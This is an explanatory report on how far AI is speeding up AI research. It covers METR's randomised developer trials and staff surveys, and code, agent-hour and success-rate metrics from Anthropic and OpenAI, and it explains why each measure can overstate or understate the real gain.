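# Whether AI Is Speeding Up AI Research, and How to Tell

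## What it means for AI to speed up AI research

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. Until a few years ago, people did almost all of it. The companies that build the most capable models, often called frontier laboratories, now use those models to help build their successors. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025, found that this practice is widespread and that researchers often start working with a new model before its public release.

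Some observers see AI's role in AI research as the start of a feedback loop in which each model speeds up the development of the next. Others compare it to earlier office tools, such as spreadsheet programs. The disagreement matters because some economic models predict that automated AI research could produce many years of progress in months, according to METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that models from Anthropic, the company behind Claude, are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

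### How a laboratory makes a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values called weights. Training sets these weights using examples. The network turns a piece of data into an output, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. A long first phase of training uses enormous quantities of text and other data. Later phases rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the algorithm strengthens the tendencies that led to high scores. All of this uses computing power, or compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

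Because full-sized models are so expensive to train, researchers test ideas on small ones first. When a researcher suspects that a change will help, such as a different network design or cleaner data, someone writes the code for it. The team trains small models with and without the change, compares them, and repeats the comparison at larger sizes, because an improvement on a small model can vanish on a big one. Changes that still help go into the main training run, which staff watch for crashes and bugs. The team then evaluates the trained model, relying heavily on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmark results often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice, a problem that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes that company's process in similar terms and adds that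 a failure at any step can hold up the whole loop.

AI now contributes to this process mainly through agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps, running programs and using other software, with limited human oversight. Toner and colleagues divide the human work roughly between research scientists, who form hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas deserve compute, and research engineers, who write the code, keep experiments running and fix what breaks. At the time of their workshop, AI helped most with the engineering. Models were also already grading other models' answers on a massive scale, and one employee of a frontier company described using AI to generate about a thousand reinforcement learning environments (practice tasks for a future model), far more than he could have made himself.

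*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, divides AI research and development into six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate) and more than sixty tasks. It rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does it with little or no human involvement. OpenAI used this scheme to classify its own agents' output from January to August 2026. Output grew in every category. Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January, and technical help and the monitoring of training runs rose notably after that, while high-level planning remained a minimal fraction. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

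### From an hour saved to a date

AI helps much more with some steps of research than with others, so a claim that it makes research "ten times faster" can mean several things. The claim could refer to any of five quantities, each of which depends on the one before it. The right-hand column illustrates each quantity using the same invented laboratory.

| Quantity | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
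| Time saved on a task | How much faster a person finishes one kind of work with AI | Coding goes 10 times as fast |
| Researcher uplift | The factor by which AI tools multiply what one researcher gets done in a given time | 1.6 |
| Research speedup | The factor by which AI multiplies the pace of a whole laboratory's AI research, at fixed compute | 1.25 |
| Pace of progress | How fast model capability rises per calendar year, from all causes together | 1.12 times the old pace |
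| Date of transformative AI | When AI changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did | 7.1 years away instead of 8 |

Suppose a researcher spends 40% of her week writing code, and an agent cuts that time to a tenth. Her usual week's work now takes 64% of a week, so she can do about 1.6 weeks' work in one. Even an instantaneous coding tool would raise that only to about 1.7, because the other 60% of her work goes no faster. Speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the remaining parts take up more of the total time, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. She might gain more by shifting towards projects that need a lot of code, if those projects are worth doing.

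AI research needs experiments as well as people, and experiments need chips. When the research organisation Forethought interviewed AI researchers for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most of them named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint. A simple formula, a version of what economists call a Cobb-Douglas function, sets research output equal to the square root of labour times the square root of compute. With compute fixed, 1.6 times the labour yields about 1.25 times the output. Models also improve because laboratories train them with more compute each year, and AI tools don't directly increase that compute. If better methods and bigger training runs each supply half of the progress, improving methods 1.25 times as fast raises the overall pace by an eighth.

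If research moves an eighth faster, an eight-year wait shortens by less than a year. The arrival date also depends on what counts as transformative AI. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, wrote that most people who came across this definition misunderstood it. The definition concerns effects on the world, so a model could pass every laboratory test and still not meet it. Participants in the Georgetown workshop disagreed about whether an AI able to do AI research would also be good at most other things. Some found this self-evident, while others expected a lag during which developers would have to collect data field by field.

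Real estimates shrink along the chain in the same way. Anthropic's staff, asked informally about a 2026 model called Claude Mythos Preview, put their productivity gain at about fourfold on average. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, doubted the figure and preferred an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that labour productivity had risen by a factor of about 1.6. Because research also needs compute, he reckoned this would raise the overall rate of progress by a factor of about 1.2. "Four times" and "1.2 times" can therefore both describe the same laboratory in the same month, and which one to quote depends on the purpose. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* prefers the labour figure for describing what an AI can do, because the figure for overall progress also depends on how scarce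 compute is.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's assessment that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled. She estimates how large an uplift in research labour would produce that doubling. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) If training compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Under the square-root formula, that takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises the figure to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. The result depends heavily on the exponent on labour. If it were two thirds instead of one half, the same gain in methods would need only about three to five times the labour. Cotra notes that her figure fits the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic staff informally report. This is weak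 support, because both numbers are rough and software engineers in a METR study that Todd cites badly overestimated their own gains from AI.

### A jump, a steeper line and a curve

Progress in AI can be plotted on a graph with the date on the horizontal axis and capability on the vertical axis, using a scale on which steady progress makes a straight line. Growth by a constant percentage, for example, is a curve on an ordinary scale but a straight line on a logarithmic one. Suppose again that transformative AI is eight years away at the present pace.

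Capability may jump once and then continue improving at its old pace. On Anthropic's index of benchmark results, Mythos Preview looked like about six months of progress in two months. Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance, which could include Anthropic catching up after a lag, and an unusually large increase in training compute that the company could not keep repeating. If he was right, later milestones would arrive four months earlier, and the eight years would become seven years and eight months. A steady but faster pace would shorten the wait far more. If the pace doubled, the wait would fall to four years, and the time to every later milestone would also halve.

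When a line keeps steepening, the past pace is no longer a guide to the future pace. If the pace doubles every year, the first year covers one year's worth of progress at today's rate, the second covers two, and the third covers four. The eighth and last year's worth takes about six weeks, so the total is a little over three years, not much less than the four years on the steeper straight line. If the distance were thirty years' worth, the straight line would take fifteen years and the curve just under five. But after two years the curve has covered only three years' worth and the straight line four, so early data could easily make the more consequential shape look like the milder one.

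Which of these shapes progress follows depends on whether the uplift keeps growing. Cotra reasons that each improvement in methods takes more work than the last, and that before AI helped much, laboratories made up for this by steadily adding people and compute. An uplift that rose to some level and stayed there would therefore produce a burst of progress that gradually fades back towards the old slope. A steeper line requires an uplift that keeps rising, and a curve requires one that rises faster still. Forethought's separate analysis of whether automated research would cause a "software intelligence explosion" also treats the question as a contest between better AI doing more research and the remaining discoveries getting harder.

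Toner and colleagues found that people at their workshop kept talking past one another because they pictured this contest differently. In one picture, AI takes over an ever larger share of the research and multiplies its productivity tenfold, then a hundredfold, as each bottleneck is overcome in turn. In a variant, AI automates just as much, but the extra research yields too little to keep the loop going, and capability levels off. Some participants applied Amdahl's law to research as a whole and expected the tasks that AI cannot do to limit its speed. Others thought that progress would keep creating new kinds of work for people, so it could be very fast while humans remained central to it.

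### From Good's argument to a company goal

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument for the steepening curve in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

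Good's argument starts with a machine that is already smarter than any person. It doesn't cover the years before that, when AI does some of the research and people do the rest, or include an estimate of how fast the explosion would be. Good also thought that building the machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, or of human thought, whereas today's labs get their results mostly from training on data. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky later recast the idea as a problem about growth rates, namely how much smarter a mind gets when it applies its abilities to improving itself. Researchers now usually call this loop recursive self-improvement.

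Automating AI research is now a corporate objective. OpenAI has announced that it wants a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, and in September 2026 it said that it had reached an intermediate goal, an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks. In the same statement, OpenAI said that it does not yet know how to get safely all the way to full recursive self-improvement, and that rapid self-improvement is not necessarily an outcome to pursue.

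### Two ways to misread the evidence

Readers of such announcements can mistake other effects for acceleration. Agents make code easier to produce, so laboratories produce more of it, whether or not they discover more. A company may tune a model to the benchmarks it reports, or use far more compute on one training run than on the last. Epoch AI warns against "streetlighting", or extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure. OpenAI gives a similar caution about its own numbers. Its experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, but its compute had also grown significantly, and it does not expect overall progress to keep pace with its measures of activity.

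It is also a mistake to conclude that there is no speedup because a claimed figure is inflated. If a claimed fourfold gain is really 1.6-fold, researchers are still working considerably faster than before, and the next model may help them more. An agent can also speed up research without completing a project alone. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* argues that for now the better route to faster research is to combine people and AI, each doing what it does well, so that the researcher learns sooner whether an idea works. Observers who wait for fully independent AI scientists would miss these gains. Waiting could also be risky, because Toner and colleagues consider it possible for research to accelerate enormously inside companies with few outward signs until the resulting systems go into use.

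More data will not necessarily prevent either mistake. People who expect fast progress can blame a model's clumsiness with a mouse and keyboard on the poor software around it, which better tools will soon fix. Those who expect slow progress can say that each newly automated task was an easy one because it was unusually simple to describe and check. Each explanation is reasonable given its assumptions. If no serious bottleneck has appeared so far, there may be none, or research may not have reached it yet.

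## How much faster individual developers work with AI

Time saved on a task is the easiest quantity in the chain for outsiders to test, because they need only programmers, tasks and a way to time the work. METR ran the best-known test of this kind in early 2025, randomly choosing which tasks participants could use AI for. AI slowed the participants down, though they believed it had sped them up. Newer tools have probably reversed the slowdown, but they have also made the experiment very hard to repeat.

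### The 2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited sixteen experienced programmers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the programmers had worked on theirs for an average of five years. METR paid them $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real pieces of work, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. The order matters because earlier field experiments counted lines of code or finished contributions, and AI can raise such counts just by making code wordier or splitting the work into smaller pieces. When AI was allowed, developers could choose their own tools or use none. They mostly used the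 code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers usually recorded their screens, and they reported how long each task took, including any changes a reviewer asked for.

Across 246 tasks, those done with AI took 19% longer. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, so the data are consistent with anything from almost no effect to a serious slowdown. Simply comparing average times gives a 34% slowdown, but the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder, so the researchers used the developers' forecasts to correct for that.

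The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%, but it had slowed them down. METR also asked experts to predict the result. Those in economics expected a 39% cut, and those in machine learning expected 38%. The developers could still generally tell which tasks would take longer, since their forecasts correlated fairly well with actual times (0.64 with AI, 0.59 without).

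The screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and showing no visible activity. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five: the developers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew the code very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked.

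Several of these explanations would not apply to someone starting a small new program or working in unfamiliar code, where Becker and colleagues thought AI might well save a lot of time. They also expected more reliable tools to speed up even their own participants. The 19% slowdown therefore applies to early-2025 tools in a demanding setting, and doesn't measure how much today's agents help. The gap between belief and measurement could remain even if the slowdown disappears, because it depends on people's judgement as well as the tools. Both findings come from only sixteen people.

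### Why the repeat broke down

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, many from smaller and younger projects. They worked on more than 800 tasks. The table shows the results METR (2026) published in February, where negative numbers mean time saved.

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
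|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so these figures alone do not establish that AI saved time. METR still thinks AI was probably helping developers more by early 2026, partly because of what developers said in interviews, but it considers its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the data suggest "material acceleration" from recent models.

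The design failed because it required people to do about half of their work without AI, and many were no longer willing to. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made more people unwilling.

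Randomisation can't correct for this, because developers choose which tasks to submit before the tasks are randomly assigned. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours by hand. AI makes no difference to six of them and cuts the other four to one hour each. With AI the whole list takes 28 hours instead of 40, a saving of 30%. If the developer withholds two of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the trial covers eight tasks that take 26 hours instead of 32, and the measured saving drops to 19%. If the developer withholds all four, the trial finds no effect. Both results are correct for the submitted tasks but understate the saving across all the developer's work. Losing the most enthusiastic developers also makes the measured saving too low.

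The argument assumes that developers know roughly where AI helps them. The 2025 trial casts doubt on that, since its participants were wrong about whether AI helped on average. If their expectations were unrelated to the real savings, AI would help as much on the withheld tasks as on the rest, and withholding them would cause no bias. The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found some evidence that the two are related. AI reduced the time taken by 6% over the whole sample, by 12% on tasks where the developer had expected to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the others. This is suggestive at best, because TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly for producing a large difference and did not estimate the uncertainty.

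TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the most accelerated ones in the data, which gave a time saving of about 20%. TFD chose values that lean towards a large effect, but even this figure could be too low. If a task takes twenty hours by hand and two with AI, the saving is 90%, and no extrapolation from the submitted tasks would come close to that.

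The trial had other problems, which METR judged less severe. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. If people tend to abandon the tasks that would take longest without AI, the remaining tasks make working without it look faster than it is. Other participants worked on something else while an agent was running and did not know how much time to report. A few said the quality of the finished work differed between the two conditions, so their times with and without AI are not directly comparable. Overall, METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound.

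### Speed, value and willingness to pay

A programmer who turns down $50 an hour rather than work without AI values it, but her choice doesn't show how much faster it makes her. In the 2025 trial, some developers found working with AI less tiring, and many kept using Cursor afterwards even though AI had slowed the group down. Speed also differs from the value of what a person gets done, because people change what they work on when some tasks start to take less time.

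METR (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who writes documents and code changes. Suppose that without AI a document takes her one hour and a code change takes five. If she spends four hours a day on each kind of work, she finishes four documents and four fifths of a code change. If AI then cuts the time for a code change to one hour, she finishes four documents and four code changes a day.

There are at least three ways to express her gain. Her old day's work would now take 4.8 hours instead of eight, so she is 1.67 times as fast on her old tasks. Her new day's work would have taken 24 hours without AI, so she is three times as fast on her new tasks. Her gain in value lies between those numbers. She makes five times as many code changes as before, but the additional ones are probably worth less to her, since she used to do without them. If the value of her day is the square root of the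 number of documents times the number of code changes, it is now 2.24 times as high. The gain in value falls between the other two for people who divide their time well and know how much AI helps with each task, but the 2025 trial gives reason to doubt that people know how much it helps.

METR calls a job that someone does only because AI has made it easy a "Cadillac task". For example, a researcher might have AI build an elaborate interactive chart for data they could have understood from a simple plot. The chart might have taken days to make by hand, so the time saved looks enormous, but nobody would have spent those days on it. Some small jobs are useful, though. When Anthropic studied how its own staff work with Claude, 8.6% of the tasks they gave to its coding agent, Claude Code, were minor improvements that people said they would typically put off, and these may add up.

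METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and tried to separate AI's effect on the value of their work from its effect on their speed. The sample included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. It was far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, while its own staff and contacts answered much more often. METR asked one question about speed and three about value. For value, respondents estimated how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would need to replace them, and what fraction of the value of their work would remain without AI.

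The median respondent to METR's survey reported working three times as fast with AI. The medians for value were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, as METR had predicted, though it had expected a wider gap. Respondents' answers to two of the questions were also noticeably inconsistent. Someone who says they would need twice as long to deliver the same value without AI should also say that about half of the value would remain without it.

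Survey respondents put the median gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and they predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. March 2025 was during the period when METR's trial measured a slowdown. The trial studied different people, so it doesn't prove the respondents wrong, but their estimate for that month is close to what the trial's participants believed at the time.

Some details suggest that the highest answers were too high. Seven people gave a factor of ten or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and is confident that both overstated their gains. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR leans towards thinking that this knowledge made their answers more accurate, though they may have overcorrected or do work that AI helps with less.

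The survey also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools. The median answer was 29% of salary for one month, which is hard to compare with a doubling in value. An employee who produces twice as much does not get twice the pay, at least not immediately, so most of the benefit goes to the employer. But people might also pay for a tool that makes work more pleasant without making it faster. METR also had to rely on a Claude model's estimates of respondents' salaries, and some people apparently offered more than they earn. METR suggests two ways to get better answers: asking employers what access is worth to them, and asking managers instead of individual workers how much more valuable their teams' output has become.

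### What Anthropic's staff report

Anthropic has asked its employees similar questions about successive models and published summaries of their answers in its system cards, the documents that accompany a model's release. All the figures below are multiples relative to working without AI.

| Model | Time | Respondents | Reported uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Fewer than 20 | Median 2, mean over 3 |
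| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Fewer than 20 | Median 2, mean 2.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | About 130 | Geometric mean about 4 |

Reported uplift appeared to double within a few months, from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, but the polls reached different people and one was much larger. With fewer than twenty respondents, a few enthusiasts can move the mean a lot. Answers for Opus 4.6 ranged from 1.3 to 8. By autumn 2026, staff were informally reporting the twelvefold uplift that Cotra compared with her own estimate.

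These questions also leave it unclear which of the engineer's three numbers respondents had in mind. METR guesses that Anthropic's staff imagine doing their current work without AI, which gives the largest number. This ambiguity may explain part of the gap between the surveys and what Anthropic's leadership has said. In February 2026, when the mean answer for Opus 4.6 was 2.5, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that coding models gave perhaps a 15–20% "total factor speed up". He seems to have meant the company's work as a whole.

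Employees may also be somewhat inclined to rate their employer's product generously. In Anthropic's 2025 *Claude at Work Survey*, the first item is the respondent's name, and later items cover how much of their work involved AI twelve months earlier, which few people can remember precisely. METR (2026) found that the survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

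Early claims about AI's contributions have also proved overstated at Anthropic. The system card for Mythos Preview describes several cases in which staff initially claimed that the model had made a major research contribution on its own. On investigation, each contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or different in kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In a separate survey of 18 people, only one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer.

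Evidence that doesn't rely on asking people suggests a smaller but still substantial gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used the growth in code per contributor at Anthropic to estimate the uplift from coding agents alone at about 2.5 times, well below the staff's figure of 4 but above Greenblatt's 1.6. The estimate is Kwa's personal opinion, and some colleagues dispute it.

### Estimating time saved from transcripts

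Coding agents record everything they do, so researchers can use those records to estimate time saved without asking anyone to give up AI. METR (2026) tried this on 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced with Claude Code in January 2026. One language model condensed the long transcripts. Another identified which requests had succeeded and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the successful work by hand. METR estimated the time each person actually spent by counting every ten-minute window in which they typed at least one message. The "time savings factor" is the estimated time by hand divided by the estimated time spent.

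The seven factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13. METR regards them as soft upper bounds on the real productivity gain, partly because the transcripts contain only tasks that people chose to give to an agent, expecting it to help. Many of those tasks would not have been done without AI. One staff member reviewed eight of their own contributions and found that they wouldn't have done about three and a half of them without AI. These made up 47% of the estimated time to do the work by hand. The model's estimates also tended to be too high. On 34 samples that people also estimated, the model's figure was typically within a factor of two or three of the human one, but usually above it. This is partly because staff tend to specialise and would finish sooner than a generic experienced engineer.

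Counting typing windows introduces errors in both directions. Someone who reads an agent's code for half an hour without typing adds nothing to the total, which makes the time saving look larger. Someone who types one quick message and leaves for a meeting adds a full ten minutes, which makes it look smaller. METR also asked several of the staff how much faster they had worked on particular days and, unusually for this subject, every answer was below the transcript-based estimate.

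Even an accurate speedup factor applies only to part of the day. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with an agent, at a factor of four, and four hours in meetings. The coding would have taken 16 hours by hand, so she has done 20 hours' work in eight, a factor of 2.5. But this factor measures the gain on the tasks she does now that she has AI. If her day before AI also consisted of four hours of coding and four of meetings, she could now do the same work in five hours, a factor of only 1.6.

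The person with the factor of 13 ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one at a time. METR's first trial timed developers on each task separately, so it may have missed gains from working on several tasks in parallel. The transcripts can't show whether the extra tasks were worth doing.

Epoch AI adapted the method to finished code, using the public contributions of 41 core developers to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three language models estimated how long each accepted change would have taken an engineer without AI, and Epoch AI added up the hours for each developer each day. The share of daily totals above 24 hours, more than anyone could do by hand, rose from 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% in the second quarter of 2026. The 2% was only two days out of 101, and the share was about 1% for the rest of 2025, so nearly all of the increase came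 in 2026.

That timing fits the release of much better agents, but the 8% depends on the models' estimates of how long changes take. For a typical change, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest, a large enough gap to put many days on the other side of the 24-hour threshold. Epoch AI also treats the estimates as an upper bound on time saved, because without AI the developers would have built less or built it differently.

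### Trials for people who won't work without AI

Some of the alternatives METR is considering still have developers do some work without AI for comparison, but try to make them more willing to do it. A trial could be short and well paid, so that developers would put up with a few days without AI. It could also give everyone the same set task, which would stop them from withholding the tasks where AI helps most, though set tasks tend to be unrealistic. In one early experiment, AI cut the time to write a very basic web server by 56%, but such programs are common in models' training data, and writing one is little like working on a large, old project.

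Another option is to randomise people instead of tasks, so that each developer uses AI for everything or for nothing. Nobody then has a reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more people may refuse to join, since they risk having to do all of their work without AI. The estimate also becomes less precise, because differences between developers no longer cancel out. To make questions about willingness to pay less hypothetical, METR proposes taking away respondents' AI tools for a month with some probability, which would give them a stronger reason to think about what the tools are worth.

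A trial could avoid the refusals almost entirely by comparing an older model with a newer one. Developers would submit their tasks as before, and each task would be randomly assigned to one of the two models. Few developers would hold back a task if the worst outcome was having to use the older model. The organisers could also hide which model was running and ask developers how much it had helped, which would test the gap between how much faster developers feel and how much faster they work with current tools.

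Such a trial measures only the gain from one model to the next. To compare today's tools with no AI, researchers would have to multiply the results of several trials. Five successive gains of 20% make a factor of about 2.5, but if each trial's speedup factor were 5% too high, the product would be 28% too high. The tasks would also change between trials as people attempted things that earlier models couldn't do. METR's estimate for its 47 new recruits in late 2025 had an interval 24 percentage points wide, so detecting an improvement as small as 10% between two models would take several times as much data.

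AI labs are in the best position to collect data on how much faster individual developers work with AI. Whenever a new model is ready for internal use, a lab could give it to a randomly chosen half of its researchers a few weeks before the others. Colleagues share code and ideas, so some of the benefit would reach the people still waiting, and the measured gain would probably be smaller than the true one.

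## What code, experiments and agent hours say about research output

Anthropic and OpenAI count much of what their staff and agents do, and in 2026 both published some of the results, including lines of code, agents' running time and how often agents finish tasks unaided. Nearly all of these numbers have risen steeply, but more activity doesn't always mean more research. The code figures are the best basis for estimating researcher uplift, because economists have standard ways to calculate how much total output rises when one input increases.

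### Code at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the number of lines of code each engineer merged into the company's shared codebase per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, once Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models began to work alone for longer. Kwa puts the figure at 2.5 times the 2021–2024 level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

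By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code, up from a few per cent before Claude Code came out in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing, according to Infobae, that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. It also reported that engineers contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

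Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not quality. Staff disagree about the quality of Claude's code, though many think it was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. People can't read code as fast as Claude writes it, so human review has become a bottleneck. A Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes before they are merged. Anthropic calculated that such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

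Some of the new code is work that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026, Claude produced more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes made a product more reliable but may have done little for research, and a count of merged lines doesn't distinguish product work from research.

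### Agent hours and experiments at OpenAI

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* puts the ratio at 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour human day. The agent total includes subagents, which are agents that another agent starts to handle part of a job. Before June, the agents had run for fewer total hours than the staff worked.

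An hour of an agent's running time can produce much more or much less than an hour of a person's work. An agent might write in ten minutes what would take a person all day, or spend a night on an approach that was never going to work. A more efficient agent would finish sooner, which would lower the ratio.

Spending figures have a similar weakness. The median researcher's daily AI use, valued at list prices, rose from more than $600 in mid-August to $2,400 by October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), which describes a second OpenAI report, published in November. At the 90th percentile, it rose from more than $7,000 to $23,000. OpenAI warned that such increases can reflect a switch to more expensive models, or changes in how the models and the software around them behave, as well as more activity.

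OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports growth in the use of tokens, the small pieces of text that models produce. Between November 2025 and June 2026, median use grew to 56 times its earlier level in the research department and 13 times in the legal department. OpenAI's lawyers are unlikely to have become 13 times as productive, so growth in token use probably overstates growth in output.

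Experiment counts measure research more directly than token counts do. But OpenAI doesn't say how much of August's record number of experiments per researcher came from agents and how much from the growth in its compute. Researchers may also run experiments that are less promising once an agent can set them up in minutes.

OpenAI's more persuasive evidence is that its researchers have made less use of two sources of human help. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had run into technical trouble. Attendance declined in 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. Posts in one of the main internal help channels also declined, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions didn't move to another channel staffed by people. Researchers have little reason to stop asking for help unless they are getting it elsewhere, so agents have probably removed a real obstacle. The declines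 don't measure how much research time the agents freed.

### How often agents succeed alone

OpenAI thinks success rates could be more informative than counts of code, though they are harder to measure. The table gives the November report's estimates of how often agents completed a task without human intervention. "Inference and serving" means running finished models and delivering their answers to users.

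| Kind of task | Period | Success without intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | March to October 2026 | 23%, rising to 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | March to October 2026 | 13%, rising to 35% |
| Monitoring training runs | 1 August to 18 October 2026 | 79% |
| Writing inference and serving code | 1 August to 18 October 2026 | 25% |

For its September report, OpenAI had an AI agent classify the outcomes. The company sorted tasks by the estimated time a person would need and left out those with an uncertain outcome. If, for example, 40 tasks out of 100 clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are unclear, the published success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. OpenAI updated its method when it compared March with October, so those rates aren't a direct continuation of the September series.

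The November rates' requirement that nobody intervene is strict. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. The rates leave out cases in which a researcher corrects an agent once and still saves time by getting half a day's work out of it.

OpenAI also cautioned that researchers may have changed what they give to agents, so the rise from 23% to 46% doesn't isolate improvement in the agents. Suppose researchers delegate equal numbers of monitoring jobs and serving-code jobs, and agents complete 79% of the first kind and 25% of the second, for an overall rate of 52%. If monitoring then grows to three quarters of the jobs, the overall rate rises to about 66%, even though the agents are no better at either kind. Monitoring did grow notably at OpenAI between January and August. But researchers who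 come to trust agents also give them vaguer and harder work, which lowers the rate and hides real improvement.

Sorting tasks by length only partly solves this problem, because a three-hour monitoring job and a three-hour coding job fall into the same band. OpenAI could separate the two effects by giving October's agents a sample of the tasks from March.

Anthropic publishes a similar measure. A Claude model reads a session with Claude Code and counts it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, 50 percentage points higher than six months earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI use different tasks, categories and judges, so their results don't show whose agents are better. The Claude judge may also overlook mistakes that the Claude agent overlooked.

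### How much of the research Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that laboratories disclose how much of their AI research and development is done by AI. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of this work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by the company's own models, so it depends on how those models distinguish leading a piece of work from helping with it.

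Claude was already writing more than 80% of the merged code in May, so leading work is a much higher standard than writing the code for it. But Claude's share of the work doesn't show how much research sped up. If people led as much work in August as they had in February, and Claude's 26% came on top of that, then the total grew by about a third. If Claude took over work that people would otherwise have led, and they spent the saved time on supervision, the total may not have grown at all. The effect on research also depends on whether the work Claude led was as valuable as the rest.

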